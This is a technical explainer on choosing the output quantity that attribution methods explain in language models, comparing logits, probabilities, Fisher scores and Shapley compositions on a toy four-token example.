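# Choosing the Output Quantity That an Attribution Explains

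## What an attribution method needs from a model's output

Feature attribution methods explain a single prediction of a machine-learning model by scoring each part of the input, such as a pixel, a table column or a word, for its share in the result. Researchers who study the inside of neural networks also score components of the model itself. The scores divide up a number, called the target of the attribution. For a model that predicts house prices, the target is the price. A language model outputs tens of thousands of numbers each time it predicts a word, so someone has to choose which of them, or which combination of them, the scores will divide.

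### Logits and probabilities

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each step it computes one raw score for every token in the vocabulary. This score is the token's logit, and it can be any real number. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

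where $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$. The division ties the tokens together. If one logit rises, the probability of every other token falls, even though the other logits have not moved.

Softmax also discards some information. Adding the same constant $c$ to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, because it multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by $e^c$, which cancels. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes logits as having an arbitrary baseline because of this property, called shift invariance. A logit of 4 is therefore meaningful only relative to other logits. The gap between two logits equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities.

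For example, suppose a small model completes the prompt "The capital of France is" and can output only four tokens: Paris, Lyon, Rome and "the". It has three input features, each equal to 1, and no bias term. Every feature adds a fixed amount to each logit.

| | Paris | Lyon | Rome | "the" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "France" adds | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| "capital" adds | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| "uniform" adds | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
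| Logit | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Probability | 0.644 | 0.237 | 0.087 | 0.032 |

"France" favours French cities and "capital" favours capitals. "Uniform" stands for anything in a prompt that raises every token's logit equally. Without it, the logits would be (3, 2, 1, 0) and the four probabilities would not change. The entropy of the distribution, $-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$, measures how spread out the prediction is. Here it is about 0.948 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), against a maximum of about 1.386 for four equally likely tokens.

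### Three families of methods

The oldest recipe comes from linear models, where practitioners multiply each coefficient by the value of its feature to see what drove a prediction. A neural network has no fixed coefficients, but it has derivatives, and Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, call the product of gradient and feature value a reasonable starting point. For a target $T$ and a feature $x_i$ the score is

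$$x_i \cdot \frac{\partial T}{\partial x_i}.$$

Backpropagation computes the derivatives. One run, called a backward pass, starts from a single number and returns its derivative with respect to every input. A vector of logits instead has a Jacobian, a table with one row of derivatives for each logit, so each feature gets one score for every token in the vocabulary.

Gradient times input fails where the function is flat. Sundararajan and colleagues give a one-feature example, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The function rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the derivative is zero, so the method gives the feature no credit, even though it alone raised the output from 0 to 1.

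Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline input $x'$ to the actual input $x$. The baseline represents the absence of the features: a black image, say, or zeros in place of the vectors that represent words. The score of feature $i$ is

$$(x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial T(x' + \alpha (x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

In the one-feature example, with the baseline at 0 and the input at 2, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average gradient is one half and the distance is 2, so the score is 1, which is the full change in the function. In general, the scores of all the features sum to $T(x) - T(x')$, a property called completeness. The scores are therefore in the units of the target $T$, such as logits or probability.

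Completeness is a good check on the arithmetic, but it doesn't help in choosing $T$ because it holds for any real-valued function that is differentiable almost everywhere. Logits, probabilities and entropies all qualify, and so do targets that nobody should care about. Integrated Gradients also satisfies linearity, which means that the scores for a weighted sum of two functions are the same weighted sum of their separate scores. This will matter for targets built from several logits.

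Other methods use no derivatives and instead remove a feature, run the model again and record the change in output. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a set of university course notes on attribution, describes doing this for text by masking one token at a time and subtracting the new output probability from the old one. The notes give the gradient formulas for a generic output $f(x)$. A student who uses both methods on one prompt could easily compute a gradient score for a logit and a removal score for a probability, then attribute the disagreement to the methods rather than to the different outputs.

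Activation patching applies the same idea inside the network. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs of the model:

1. Run the model on a clean prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and store the internal activations.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt such as "The Colosseum is in" and record the output.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite the activation of one component with its stored value from the clean run.

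If the third run restores "Paris", the component carries information that matters for the answer. Repeating the third run for every component shows where in the network such information is carried.

Swapping activations between prompts is more selective than zeroing them. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that the activations for "The Colosseum is in" hold many facts, including that the sentence is in English, that it concerns a location and that the landmark is the Colosseum. Zeroing a component damages whatever it held, while patching from "The Louvre is in" changes only the landmark. Patching clean activations into a corrupted run shows which ones are sufficient to restore the behaviour, and patching corrupted activations into a clean run shows which are necessary for it.

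Each of these runs outputs a full vector of logits, so measuring whether a patch "brings back Paris" requires reducing that vector to a number. Zhang and Nanda define the patching effect as the gap in performance between the corrupted and patched runs under some metric, which is the patching literature's word for the target. The metrics they list are the probability of the right answer, the logit of the right answer minus that of the wrong one, and the KL divergence, a non-negative measure of how far the output distribution is from that of the clean run.

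The effect of removing a feature can be computed for all the logits at once, since vectors can be subtracted just as numbers can, but ranking features by that effect requires a single number for each. In the four-token model, removing "France" lowers the logits by (2, 2, 0, 0), removing "capital" lowers them by (1, 0, 1, 0), and removing "uniform" lowers them by (1, 1, 1, 1). Removing "France" has a bigger effect than removing "uniform" if we compare the largest entries, but the effects are equal if we compare the sums. A ranking needs a rule for ordering these lists, and any such rule turns each list into a single number. An analyst can keep every list and not rank the features, but the lists get longer as the vocabulary grows.

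The four-token model's logits are linear in the features. With zero as the baseline, and with removal meaning that a feature drops from 1 to 0, all three families of methods therefore give identical scores for any single logit or weighted sum of logits. If two such targets produce different rankings on this model, the choice of method cannot be the cause. Probabilities and entropy are nonlinear functions of the features, so the choice of method can also affect their scores.

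### The class score

The habit of explaining one output comes from image classification. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) trained a network on 1.2 million photographs with 1,000 possible labels. To find out which pixels mattered for a label, they took the derivative of that label's score with respect to every pixel, kept its magnitude (the largest over the colour channels) and drew the result as a map. This took one backward pass per image. For their illustrations, they used the label with the highest score. Choosing the output was straightforward because a person looking at a picture of a dog wants to know why the network classified it as "dog", and the network has a score for that label.

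In the same paper, Simonyan and colleagues also generated artificial images that maximise a class. For this they used the raw class score instead of the softmax probability, because an image can raise the probability of "dog" merely by lowering the scores of the other 999 labels. They also tried the probability and found the images less striking. Four years later, Sundararajan and colleagues defined attribution for a function with values between 0 and 1, a range that suits a probability but not a raw score. Both papers explain "the class", but they use different quantities for it.

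Attribution methods for language models kept this convention, although the conditions that made it easy to apply to classifiers no longer hold. An image classifier gives one answer per image, chosen from a list of labels that its designers wrote. A language model's output comes from a vocabulary that wasn't written as a list of answers to a question. In the four-token model, for example, "the" may be the start of "the city of Paris", in which case it is hardly an alternative to "Paris". A real model also makes a new prediction for each token it generates, so the user must choose which prediction to explain before choosing a number to represent it.

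### The target as a separate choice

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, gave the choice a place of its own in the theory. They examined 26 explanation methods that work by withholding features and found that three decisions specify each of them:

- how the method removes features, for instance by setting them to zero or by averaging over plausible replacements;
- what model behaviour it analyses;
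- how it summarises the influence of each feature, for instance by removing features one at a time or by averaging over many subsets.

The decisions are independent, so any option for one can be combined with any option for the others. Covert and colleagues showed this by recombining the options into more than 60 new methods.

The second decision is the choice of target, which in their notation is a function $u$ that assigns a real number to every subset of the features. With $D$ for the full set, the score for removing feature $i$ alone is $u(D) - u(D \setminus \{i\})$. Some of the methods they found use the prediction itself as the target. Others use the loss (the penalty for a wrong prediction) on one example or over a whole dataset, or measure how far the prediction from a subset differs from the full prediction. When a model has several classes, methods usually take the single output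 for the class of interest. Occlusion and CXPlain, both in their catalogue, remove features one at a time by replacing them with zeros, but Occlusion tracks the prediction while CXPlain tracks the loss against the true label. A feature that makes the model more confident in a wrong answer therefore counts in favour of the prediction under Occlusion and against the model's accuracy under CXPlain.

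Covert and colleagues also remarked that many earlier papers had discussed how to remove features, but only a few had explicitly considered which behaviour to explain. The imbalance still appears in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), which organises the field around five mathematical choices that do not include the output. The paper instead sets the output beforehand by defining the model as a function with one real value, which for a classifier with many classes is the logit of one class. The first item on its ten-item reporting checklist is the model and the scalar output, whether that is a logit, a probability, a loss or something else, because it "fixes the target of attribution". Programmers must choose an output before their code will run. *Attribution Parameterization*, part of the documentation for TruLens, a software library for explaining models, calls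 this target the "quantity of interest". It is usually the output of one neuron, though it may be a sum over several.

In the most recent formal statement, *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) argues that attribution scores for a language model have no fixed meaning until the analyst has specified five things, whose initials spell SCOPE. Four of them are easy to specify for the small model.

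| Part of the contract | What it specifies | In the four-token model |
|---|---|---|
| S, model score | the quantity that the scores divide, such as a logit, probability or loss | open |
| C, conditioning | what stays fixed during the attribution | nothing |
| O, output | the prediction or text to explain | the next token after the prompt |
| P, process | how the model generates its output | a single prediction step |
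| E, eligible features | what may receive credit | "France", "capital", "uniform" |

In this report, "target" means S, whereas Nguyen uses the word for O, the piece of output under explanation. An analyst who has chosen the token "Paris" as O can still choose its logit, log-probability or probability as S. In Nguyen's experiments, that choice alone changed how the prompt's words ranked by attribution.

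The other parts of the contract can change the credit just as much. In Nguyen's example, a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". If every earlier token may receive credit for "noir", most of it goes to "Le chien est", the words the model has just written. If those words stay fixed and only the prompt is eligible, the credit goes to "black". The model score is the same in both cases. A contract makes such differences visible, but Nguyen leaves the choice of contract to the purpose of the explanation.

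Which feature matters most in the four-token model can't be determined until S is chosen. "France" makes the largest additions to any logit, but it adds the same amount to Paris and Lyon. "Capital" adds less but is the only feature that separates them. "Uniform" raises all four logits equally, so it changes no probability.

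## Explaining every output at once, and what it costs

An analyst who doesn't want to choose a target can try to score the features for every token in the vocabulary. This produces a table with a row for each feature and a column for each token. The table given for the four-token model has this form. Its row for "France" is (2, 2, 0, 0), and each column adds up to that token's logit.

Combining the table's columns also gives the scores for many targets that have no column of their own. Integrated Gradients, gradient times input and the removal of single features are all linear in the output being explained, so a weighted sum of columns gives the scores for the same weighted sum of logits. For example, subtracting the Lyon column from the Paris column gives the scores for the gap between those two logits, which are 0 for "France", 1 for "capital" and 0 for "uniform".

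For nonlinear targets such as probability and entropy, the column weights depend on the input. For a gradient at one input, the chain rule gives each column's weight as the derivative of the target with respect to that token's logit. Integrated Gradients needs a new table at each point along its path because these weights change from point to point.

An analyst with the table can put off choosing a target, or try several. The expense lies in filling it.

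### One backward pass per number

Computing the Jacobian of the logits takes one backward pass for every token in the vocabulary. Llama 3.2 1B, a Meta language model with about a billion parameters, has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, according to its configuration file on Hugging Face. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.069 seconds per forward pass and 0.027 seconds per backward pass on a single workstation graphics card. At that speed, computing the full Jacobian for one predicted token takes about 58 minutes.

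There is an exact shortcut. The model computes its logits from a much shorter vector, the final hidden state $y$, which in Llama 3.2 1B has 2,048 entries. It multiplies $y$ by the unembedding matrix $W$, which has one row per token, so that $z = Wy$. If $x_t$ is the vector that represents prompt token $t$, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial x_t} = W J_t, \qquad J_t = \frac{\partial y}{\partial x_t}.$$

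The analyst can therefore run one backward pass for each entry of $y$ and obtain all 128,256 columns by matrix multiplication. That takes 2,048 passes, or about 55 seconds. Liu and colleagues consider even this computationally demanding for modern models. In their own methods, they choose one direction $v$ in the hidden space, which determines the target, and compute only $v^\top J_t$. This takes a single pass for all prompt tokens together.

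| Computation for one predicted token | Passes | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient of one target | 1 backward | 0.027 s |
| Gradient of every hidden entry | 2,048 backward | 55 s |
| Gradient of every logit, one by one | 128,256 backward | 58 min |
| Integrated Gradients for every hidden entry, 100 steps | 204,800 backward | 92 min |
| Removal of each token in a 50-token prompt | 50 forward | 3.5 s |

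These times are rough estimates. Liu and colleagues timed a short translation prompt, probably on the three-billion-parameter version of the model, so the figures for the 1B model are more likely too high than too low. Running passes in parallel would shorten the wait but not reduce the total computation.

Software can also differentiate from inputs to outputs, which is called forward mode. A forward-mode run starts from a small change to the input and returns the resulting rate of change of every logit. This suits gradient times input, because a prompt token's score for a logit is the rate at which that logit changes as the token's vector is scaled up. One run fills a row of the table, so a 50-token prompt needs 50 runs instead of 2,048 backward passes. Forward mode does not help Liu and colleagues, who score a token by the length of its gradient vector. That length depends on every direction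 in which the token's vector could change, and each direction would need its own run.

### Methods that return every token anyway

Removal methods and activation patching don't need a backward pass for each token, because each of their forward passes outputs all the logits and so fills a complete row of the table.

Linear read-outs fill all the rows in one run. *DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) splits the vector that the model holds at each position into additive parts, for instance one for each prompt token, and carries the parts separately through the network. It keeps the neuron activations and the attention weights, which set how much each position draws on the others, at their values from the ordinary run. With the attention weights fixed, an attention layer acts linearly, so its output for the whole vector is the sum of its outputs for the parts. *DePass* still has to divide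 each neuron's output among the parts, and it does this with a softmax that gives a larger share to the parts that match the neuron's input weights more strongly.

After the last layer, multiplying a part by a token's row of $W$ gives that part's contribution to the token's logit. The contributions of all the parts add up exactly to the logit. Multiplying a part by the whole of $W$ gives its contributions to every token's logit at once.

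The exact sum is weaker evidence than it seems, because the contributions would add up under any rule for dividing the neurons' output. DePass keeps the attention weights fixed, so a prompt token gets no credit for changing where the model attends. Hong and colleagues therefore tested the scores by masking tokens. On Llama 2 13B, masking the tokens that DePass ranked highest lowered the probability of the right answer more than masking those chosen by gradient-based or attention-based methods. When they kept only the top-ranked tokens, the methods did about equally well.

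In one of their examples, the model outputs "Germany" after a sentence about an artist who lives in Berlin. The word "capital" contributes 5.27 to the logit of "Germany", and "Berlin" contributes 3.48. These numbers come from one column of the table. "Capital" may well raise the logits of other countries too, but an analyst would have to check their columns to find out.

For a 50-token prompt and a vocabulary of 128,256, the table has about 6.4 million entries. When a forward pass returns them all without extra computation, the obstacle is reading so many.

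Reward models avoid the problem because they return a single number, which rates the quality of a response to a prompt. Developers use these ratings to train language models on human preferences. A reward model multiplies its final hidden state by a single vector $w_r$ instead of the matrix $W$, so the table has one column. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) presents a software library that adapts interpretability tools to these models. Nadaf considers the single output one of the ways reward models are easier to study than language models.

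Some reward models have several outputs. ArmoRM, one of the two that Nadaf studied, scores 19 objectives and combines them with weights that depend on the prompt. The library averages the 19 directions into one by default, but it can return them separately. If a component raises one objective and lowers another by the same amount, the two effects cancel in the average.

Attribution methods can disagree about which components matter even when a model has a single output. Nadaf scored each component of the two models by its linear contribution to the reward, then patched the same components to measure their causal effect, using about 695 pairs of responses per model. The rank correlation between the two scores, which would be 1 if they ranked the components identically, averaged −0.256 for Skywork, the reward model with a single output, and −0.027 for ArmoRM. Nadaf suspects that other pathways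 compensate when a patch disturbs one of them. The reward is clearly the quantity to explain in both models, yet the linear scores failed to predict the effects of patching. The same caution applies to each column of a language model's table.

### Combining the outputs before or after attribution

An analyst who wants a ranking can combine the logits and attribute the result, which takes one backward pass, or attribute every logit and then combine the scores in each row. The two rankings differ because effects of opposite sign can cancel when the logits are combined first.

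Because of shift invariance, an analyst might reasonably subtract the mean logit from each logit first. In the four-token model this changes the rows to (1, 1, −1, −1) for "France", (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5) for "capital" and (0, 0, 0, 0) for "uniform". If the analyst then attributes the sum of the centred logits, every feature gets zero, which is the extreme case. This would happen in any model, because centred logits always sum to zero and the derivative of a constant is zero. The sum of all the probabilities fails for the same reason, since it is always 1. Sums over just the top few tokens cancel in part, and how much depends on whether a feature moves those tokens together.

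Taking the length of each row after attribution prevents cancellation. The length is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, so negative effects count as much as positive ones.

| How the row becomes a number | "France" | "capital" | "uniform" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the raw logits | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Sum of the centred logits | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Length of the raw row | 2.83 | 1.41 | 2 |
| Length of the centred row | 2 | 1 | 0 |

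The raw length still ranks "uniform" above "capital", although "uniform" has no effect on any probability. Only the length of the centred row gives "uniform" a score of zero and keeps credit for the other two features. But these scores no longer come from a single target, so one backward pass cannot produce them. The hidden-state route takes 2,048 backward passes.

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, accepted that kind of drawback for a different purpose: to break a network's weights into separate mechanisms, such as the one that stores the fact that the sky is blue. Their method, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition, trains a set of components that must add up to the network's full list of weights. Each component must be simple, and only a few should be necessary for any one input.

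The third condition requires a score for how much each component matters on a given input. Computing it exactly by removing every possible combination of components would be far too slow, so Braun and colleagues approximate it with gradients. They run one backward pass per output dimension and combine the results into one score per component. Training then adjusts the highest-scoring components until they reproduce the network's whole output on their own.

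If the method took the gradient of the sum of the outputs, it would take only one pass, but a component that raised one output and lowered another equally would have its effects cancel. It would score zero and not be selected, and the remaining components could not reproduce either output. Braun and colleagues tested the method on three toy models with known mechanisms and recovered those mechanisms with a small error. A vocabulary-sized output would require far more computation, and they list the amount of computation among the problems to solve next.

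In a footnote they suggest that random source vectors might cut the work to a single backward pass. The idea rests on a simple piece of probability. Give every token a random sign, +1 or −1, with equal chances, and use the signed sum of the logits as the target:

$$T_r = \sum_k r_k z_k.$$

One backward pass gives feature $i$ the score $\sum_k r_k a_{ik}$, where $r_k$ is a random sign and $a_{ik}$ is the feature's entry for token $k$. When we square this score, the products of different entries average to zero and only the squared entries remain, so the expected square is $\sum_k a_{ik}^2$, the squared length of the feature's row. If we first subtract the mean from the signs, we get the squared length of the centred row instead.

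The centred row of "France", (1, 1, −1, −1), shows both the method and its weakness. There are 16 ways to assign four signs. Six of them give a score of 0, eight give 2 or −2, and two give 4 or −4. The squared scores average 4, the correct squared length, but more than a third of single draws give "France" no credit. The plain sum that cancelled earlier is the draw in which every sign is positive.

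Averaging over several draws fixes this. With $m$ draws, the typical relative error of the squared length is at most $\sqrt{2/m}$, however large the vocabulary is, so it is at most 20% with fifty draws and 10% with two hundred. Two hundred backward passes take about 5.4 seconds at the speed Liu and colleagues report, a tenth of the time for the exact answer. One pass would be enough for Braun and colleagues only if errors averaged out over the many training inputs, and it would be a poor basis for explaining a single prediction.

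### Weighting tokens by their probability

The length of a row counts every token equally. Most of the 128,256 tokens have almost no chance of coming next, and a feature that rearranges the logits of thousands of them gets a long row while barely changing the prediction. The Fisher information matrix corrects for this by weighting tokens by their predicted probabilities. For features $x$ its definition is

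$$F = \sum_k p_k \, (\nabla_x \log p_k)(\nabla_x \log p_k)^\top.$$

For a softmax output this simplifies. If $A$ is the Jacobian, with one row of derivatives per token, then

$$F = A^\top (\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top) A.$$

Each diagonal entry is the variance of a feature's effects on the logits, with each token weighted by its probability. "France" adds 2 to the French cities, which have a combined probability of 0.881, and 0 to the other tokens. The variance is $4 \times 0.881 \times 0.119$, or about 0.420. "Capital" adds 1 to tokens with a combined probability of 0.731, so its entry is about 0.197. "Uniform" adds the same amount to every token, and its entry is 0 because variance is shift-invariant. The diagonal is (0.420, 0.197, 0).

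The off-diagonal entries measure how much two features' effects on the distribution overlap. Here they are all zero. "Uniform" has no effect, and "France" and "capital" happen to act independently, since Paris has 73.1% of the probability on French cities and Rome has 73.1% of the rest.

The matrix can also be used to approximate the KL divergence caused by a small change in the features. For a change $\delta$, the divergence is about $\frac{1}{2}\delta^\top F \delta$. Removing a whole feature is a larger change, so the approximation is less accurate. It gives divergences of 0.210 for "France" and 0.098 for "capital", while the true values are 0.328 and 0.111. The ranking is still correct in this example, but the true gap between the two features is about twice the approximate one.

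Liu and colleagues apply the matrix $F$ to the final hidden state, where it equals $W^\top(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top)W$. This step requires no backward pass because the formula uses only the unembedding matrix and the predicted probabilities. They then carry $F$ back to prompt token $t$ as $J_t^\top F J_t$. They call the sum of the resulting matrix's diagonal entries the total information. It is proportional to the average divergence caused by a small random change to the token's vector.

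The exact total would again need all 2,048 passes. To save most of them, Liu and colleagues split $F$ into perpendicular directions $u_1, u_2, \ldots$, ordered by how strongly a movement along each changes the distribution. With $\lambda_i$ for the strength of direction $i$, the total information is

$$\sum_i \lambda_i \, \| u_i^\top J_t \|^2,$$

and each term costs one pass. In Llama 3.2 1B, averaged over 1,000 passages of fiction, the first direction accounts for about 37% of the sensitivity in $F$ and the first ten for about 65%. Reaching nearly all of it takes about a thousand. Their Fisher Scope keeps only the first, and in their deletion tests the further directions added little.

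Keeping one direction still means choosing a scalar, although the model's prediction now determines which one. In the four-token model, with the three features used as the hidden state, the first direction is "France" alone and holds 68% of the total. A score based on it gives "capital" zero, although "capital" is the only feature that separates Paris from Lyon. On a real prompt, how much the score misses depends on whether the word of interest acts through the leading direction, and an average over many passages cannot guarantee that it does.

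The analyst can also estimate $F$ directly from its definition, by drawing tokens at random from the model's predicted distribution and averaging the squared gradients of their log-probabilities. This targets the tokens that matter, but it converges slowly when the prediction is confident. For "France", drawing Paris or Lyon gives a squared gradient of 0.057, and drawing one of the other two tokens gives 3.10. Five draws will miss both of those other tokens about half the time, and the estimate will then be 0.057 instead of 0.420.

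### Scores that keep their direction

Neither lengths nor Fisher scores show which way a feature pushes. The entry of 0.420 for "France" would be the same if the word had favoured non-French tokens equally strongly. Keeping the direction is feasible for a few possible outputs.

In *Explaining a probabilistic prediction on the simplex with Shapley compositions*, Noé, Perelló-Nieto and colleagues (2024) explain every output at once by making each feature's score a probability distribution. They start from the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Under this rule, a feature's score is the change in output when it joins the model, averaged over every order in which the features could join. The rule requires the output to be a single number, so practitioners with several classes usually apply it to each class separately. Noé and colleagues object that this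 ignores how the probabilities depend on one another.

They replace ordinary arithmetic with operations suited to distributions. "Adding" two distributions means multiplying them entry by entry and rescaling the result to sum to 1. "Multiplying" a distribution by a number means raising each entry to that power and rescaling. The uniform distribution serves as zero. The set of all distributions over a fixed list of outcomes is a simplex, and these operations give it the Aitchison geometry. Addition in this geometry has the form of Bayes's rule, a connection that *The distribution of calibrated likelihood functions on the probability-likelihood Aitchison simplex* (2025) also uses. A feature's score therefore acts on the baseline prediction as a likelihood acts on a prior.

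In the four-token model, with zeros for absent features, the baseline prediction is uniform. The scores, or Shapley compositions, are as follows.

| | Paris | Lyon | Rome | "the" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "France" | 0.440 | 0.440 | 0.060 | 0.060 |
| "capital" | 0.366 | 0.134 | 0.366 | 0.134 |
| "uniform" | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Multiplying the three rows together and rescaling gives the model's prediction of 0.644, 0.237, 0.087 and 0.032. "Uniform" gets the distribution that changes nothing.

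Noé and colleagues prove that no other score satisfies the Shapley axioms in this geometry. Under these axioms, the scores must combine to give the full change from the baseline to the prediction, two features that always make the same difference must receive the same score, and the scores for a combination of two models must be the same combination of the two models' scores. The result is close to the ordinary Shapley case because taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition. For a softmax model, a feature's composition is therefore the softmax of a list of its ordinary Shapley values, one for each logit. The softmax removes whatever the feature adds equally to all the logits.

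With three classes, an analyst can draw each score as an arrow on a two-dimensional plot. Noé and colleagues use coordinates in which one axis compares the first two classes and the other compares the third with both of them. An arrow's direction shows which classes the feature favours, and its length shows how strongly. The arrows lead from the baseline to the prediction when placed end to end. In these coordinates, an arrow's length equals the length of the centred row of logits, which is 2 for "France", 1 for "capital" and 0 for "uniform".

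The map needs one dimension fewer than there are classes. For Llama 3.2 1B, that is 128,255 dimensions, too many to draw. Averaging over every order of 50 prompt tokens is also infeasible, so an analyst would have to sample the orders. Shapley compositions work well for a classifier with a handful of labels, but for a language model they properly define the table without helping the analyst interpret it.

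### Attribution through the decoder

The strongest experimental case for keeping several dimensions comes from computer vision. A network that predicts where a person is looking outputs a vector of three raw numbers. A fixed final step, the decoder, divides this vector by its length to get a direction. The vectors $z$ and $2z$ give the same direction, just as the logits (4, 3, 2, 1) and (3, 2, 1, 0) give the same probabilities. Bin Zaqy and Bent (2026) point out in *Attribution Through the Decoder* that attribution methods usually work on the raw numbers and can therefore credit pixels that affect only the length.

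Their remedy is to differentiate the decoder along with the network. If $p$ is the decoded direction, the derivative of the decoder is

$$\frac{1}{\|z\|}(I - pp^\top),$$

which removes any change in length and keeps the sideways changes. In a language model the softmax is the decoder, and the corresponding matrix is $\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top$, the one in the middle of the Fisher formula.

The test of the remedy used images in which the left half determined the direction and the right half determined only the length. Separate branches of the network processed the two halves, so the right half could not affect the prediction. The usual approach scored each pixel by the length of its raw row of derivatives, the same quantity that gives "uniform" a score of 2. In the worst case, it assigned 72% of the credit to the irrelevant half. With the decoder included, the irrelevant half received less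 than 0.1%.

The test favoured the remedy. When a single network processed both halves, the difference between most of the methods almost disappeared, though that network also differed in depth and other respects. In a more controlled experiment, Bin Zaqy and Bent gradually mixed information from the left half into the branch for length. The remedy's advantage fell by 38% over the range they tested but remained large.

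A single target is still not sufficient after the irrelevant changes are removed. Bin Zaqy and Bent prove that every smooth scalar target has blind points. The raw vectors of any given length form a sphere, and the target reaches a highest and a lowest value somewhere on it. At both places, a small step along the sphere changes the predicted direction but leaves the target unchanged to first order, so every length has at least two blind points. For a network that outputs the sine and cosine of an angle, the sum of the two outputs is blind at 45 and 225 degrees, where it reaches its maximum and minimum.

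Bin Zaqy and Bent then measured the practical effect on photographs of objects such as cars and chairs, using a network that predicts how the object is rotated. The network outputs six numbers, and the decoder turns them into a rotation, which can vary in three independent ways. They made heat maps for three choices of what to explain, using Grad-CAM, which relies on gradients at an internal layer. They then deleted between 10% and 90% of the pixels, starting with the highest-ranked, and recorded how much the predicted rotation changed on average.

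| What the heat map explains | Ignores changes the decoder discards | Average turn after deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the six raw outputs | no | 48.9° |
| Sum of the entries of the decoded rotation matrix | yes | 49.2° |
| All three directions of rotation, combined by their length | yes | 63.0° |

Both sums did about equally badly, so accounting for the decoder made no detectable difference when the target was a single number. Keeping all three directions gained about 14 degrees. The gain appeared across five training runs of one type of network. Part of it may come from negative values, which the combined map kept and the heat maps for the two sums discarded.

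The paper's other results are mixed. For gaze, deleting 10% of the pixels moved the prediction by 6.50 degrees when the attribution kept all the directions, and by 4.52 degrees when it used the sum of the outputs. The order reversed once most of the image had been deleted. A removal method, which covered parts of the image and recorded how far the gaze moved, beat both on the one trained network where all three were compared. On a second rotation task, the advantage held with Grad-CAM but disappeared with a related method, LayerCAM. On a task of telling the time of day from photographs of plants, the decoder-aware version of Grad-CAM did better on two networks and worse on two.

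On 100 images from the plant task, Bin Zaqy and Bent compared six Grad-CAM targets with a deletion test. The two that ignored the length of the output vector came last, moving the predicted time by about 1.65 hours. The raw cosine output came first, at 2.95 hours, although it is only half of the prediction. Deleting a pixel can have effects that a gradient at one point misses, so Bin Zaqy and Bent do not conclude that the test is wrong. They recommend checking separately that a target ignores irrelevant changes and that its scores find influential inputs.

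Bin Zaqy and Bent also warn that a stored table of Integrated Gradients can give wrong attributions for a target chosen later. They consider a function with two inputs, $a$ and $b$, whose raw outputs are $e^b \sin a$ and $e^b \cos a$. The decoded angle is $a$, and $b$ affects only the length. Attributing the angle at every step of the path gives $b$ a score of zero. Computing Integrated Gradients for the two raw outputs first and applying the decoder's weights only at the end gives $b$ about −2.56, because the weights change along the path and the stored averages lack the information needed to apply them correctly. Stored averages have the same defect for probabilities and entropies, which are nonlinear in the logits.

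The blind-point theorem does not apply to logits. Its proof relies on a sphere, where a smooth function must have a highest and a lowest point, whereas logits can grow without limit. The gap between the Paris and Lyon logits, for example, changes at the same rate everywhere when either logit changes. But with four tokens, the prediction can change in three independent ways, and a single target still responds to only one of them at any given point. The Paris–Lyon gap gives "France" a score of zero whatever the logits are, although removing "France" changes the distribution more than removing any other feature.

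## One token: logit, log-probability or probability

The simplest target is the score of a single token, usually the one the model predicts. An analyst can take that score before the softmax, as the logit $z_t$, or after it, as the probability $p_t$ or its logarithm. All three put the tokens of the vocabulary in the same order. The choice between logit and probability can still change how an attribution ranks features, because a feature can raise a token's logit without raising its probability.

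### The three gradients

Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula gives

$$\ln p_t = z_t - \ln \sum_j e^{z_j}.$$

The last term depends on every logit. By the chain rule, its gradient is the average of all the tokens' logit gradients, weighted by their probabilities. The gradients of the logit, the log-probability and the probability are therefore

$$\nabla z_t, \qquad \nabla \ln p_t = \nabla z_t - \sum_j p_j \nabla z_j, \qquad \nabla p_t = p_t \, \nabla \ln p_t.$$

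The log-probability gradient measures how much more a feature raises the logit of token $t$ than the probability-weighted average logit of all tokens. The probability gradient is the log-probability gradient multiplied by $p_t$.

In the four-token model every feature equals 1, so gradient times input is just the gradient. For "Paris" the scores are as follows.

| Target | "France" | "capital" | "uniform" |
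|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Log-probability | 0.238 | 0.269 | 0 |
| Probability | 0.154 | 0.173 | 0 |

The "France" feature adds 2 to the Paris logit and 1.762 to the average token's logit, a difference of 0.238. "Capital" adds 1 to the Paris logit and 0.731 to the average, a difference of 0.269. "Capital" therefore ranks above "France" on this difference, although "France" adds more to the Paris logit. "Uniform" adds 1 to every token's logit, so its difference is zero.

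The same gradient can be written as a sum over rival tokens, which makes the flip easier to see:

$$\nabla \ln p_t = \sum_j p_j \, (\nabla z_t - \nabla z_j).$$

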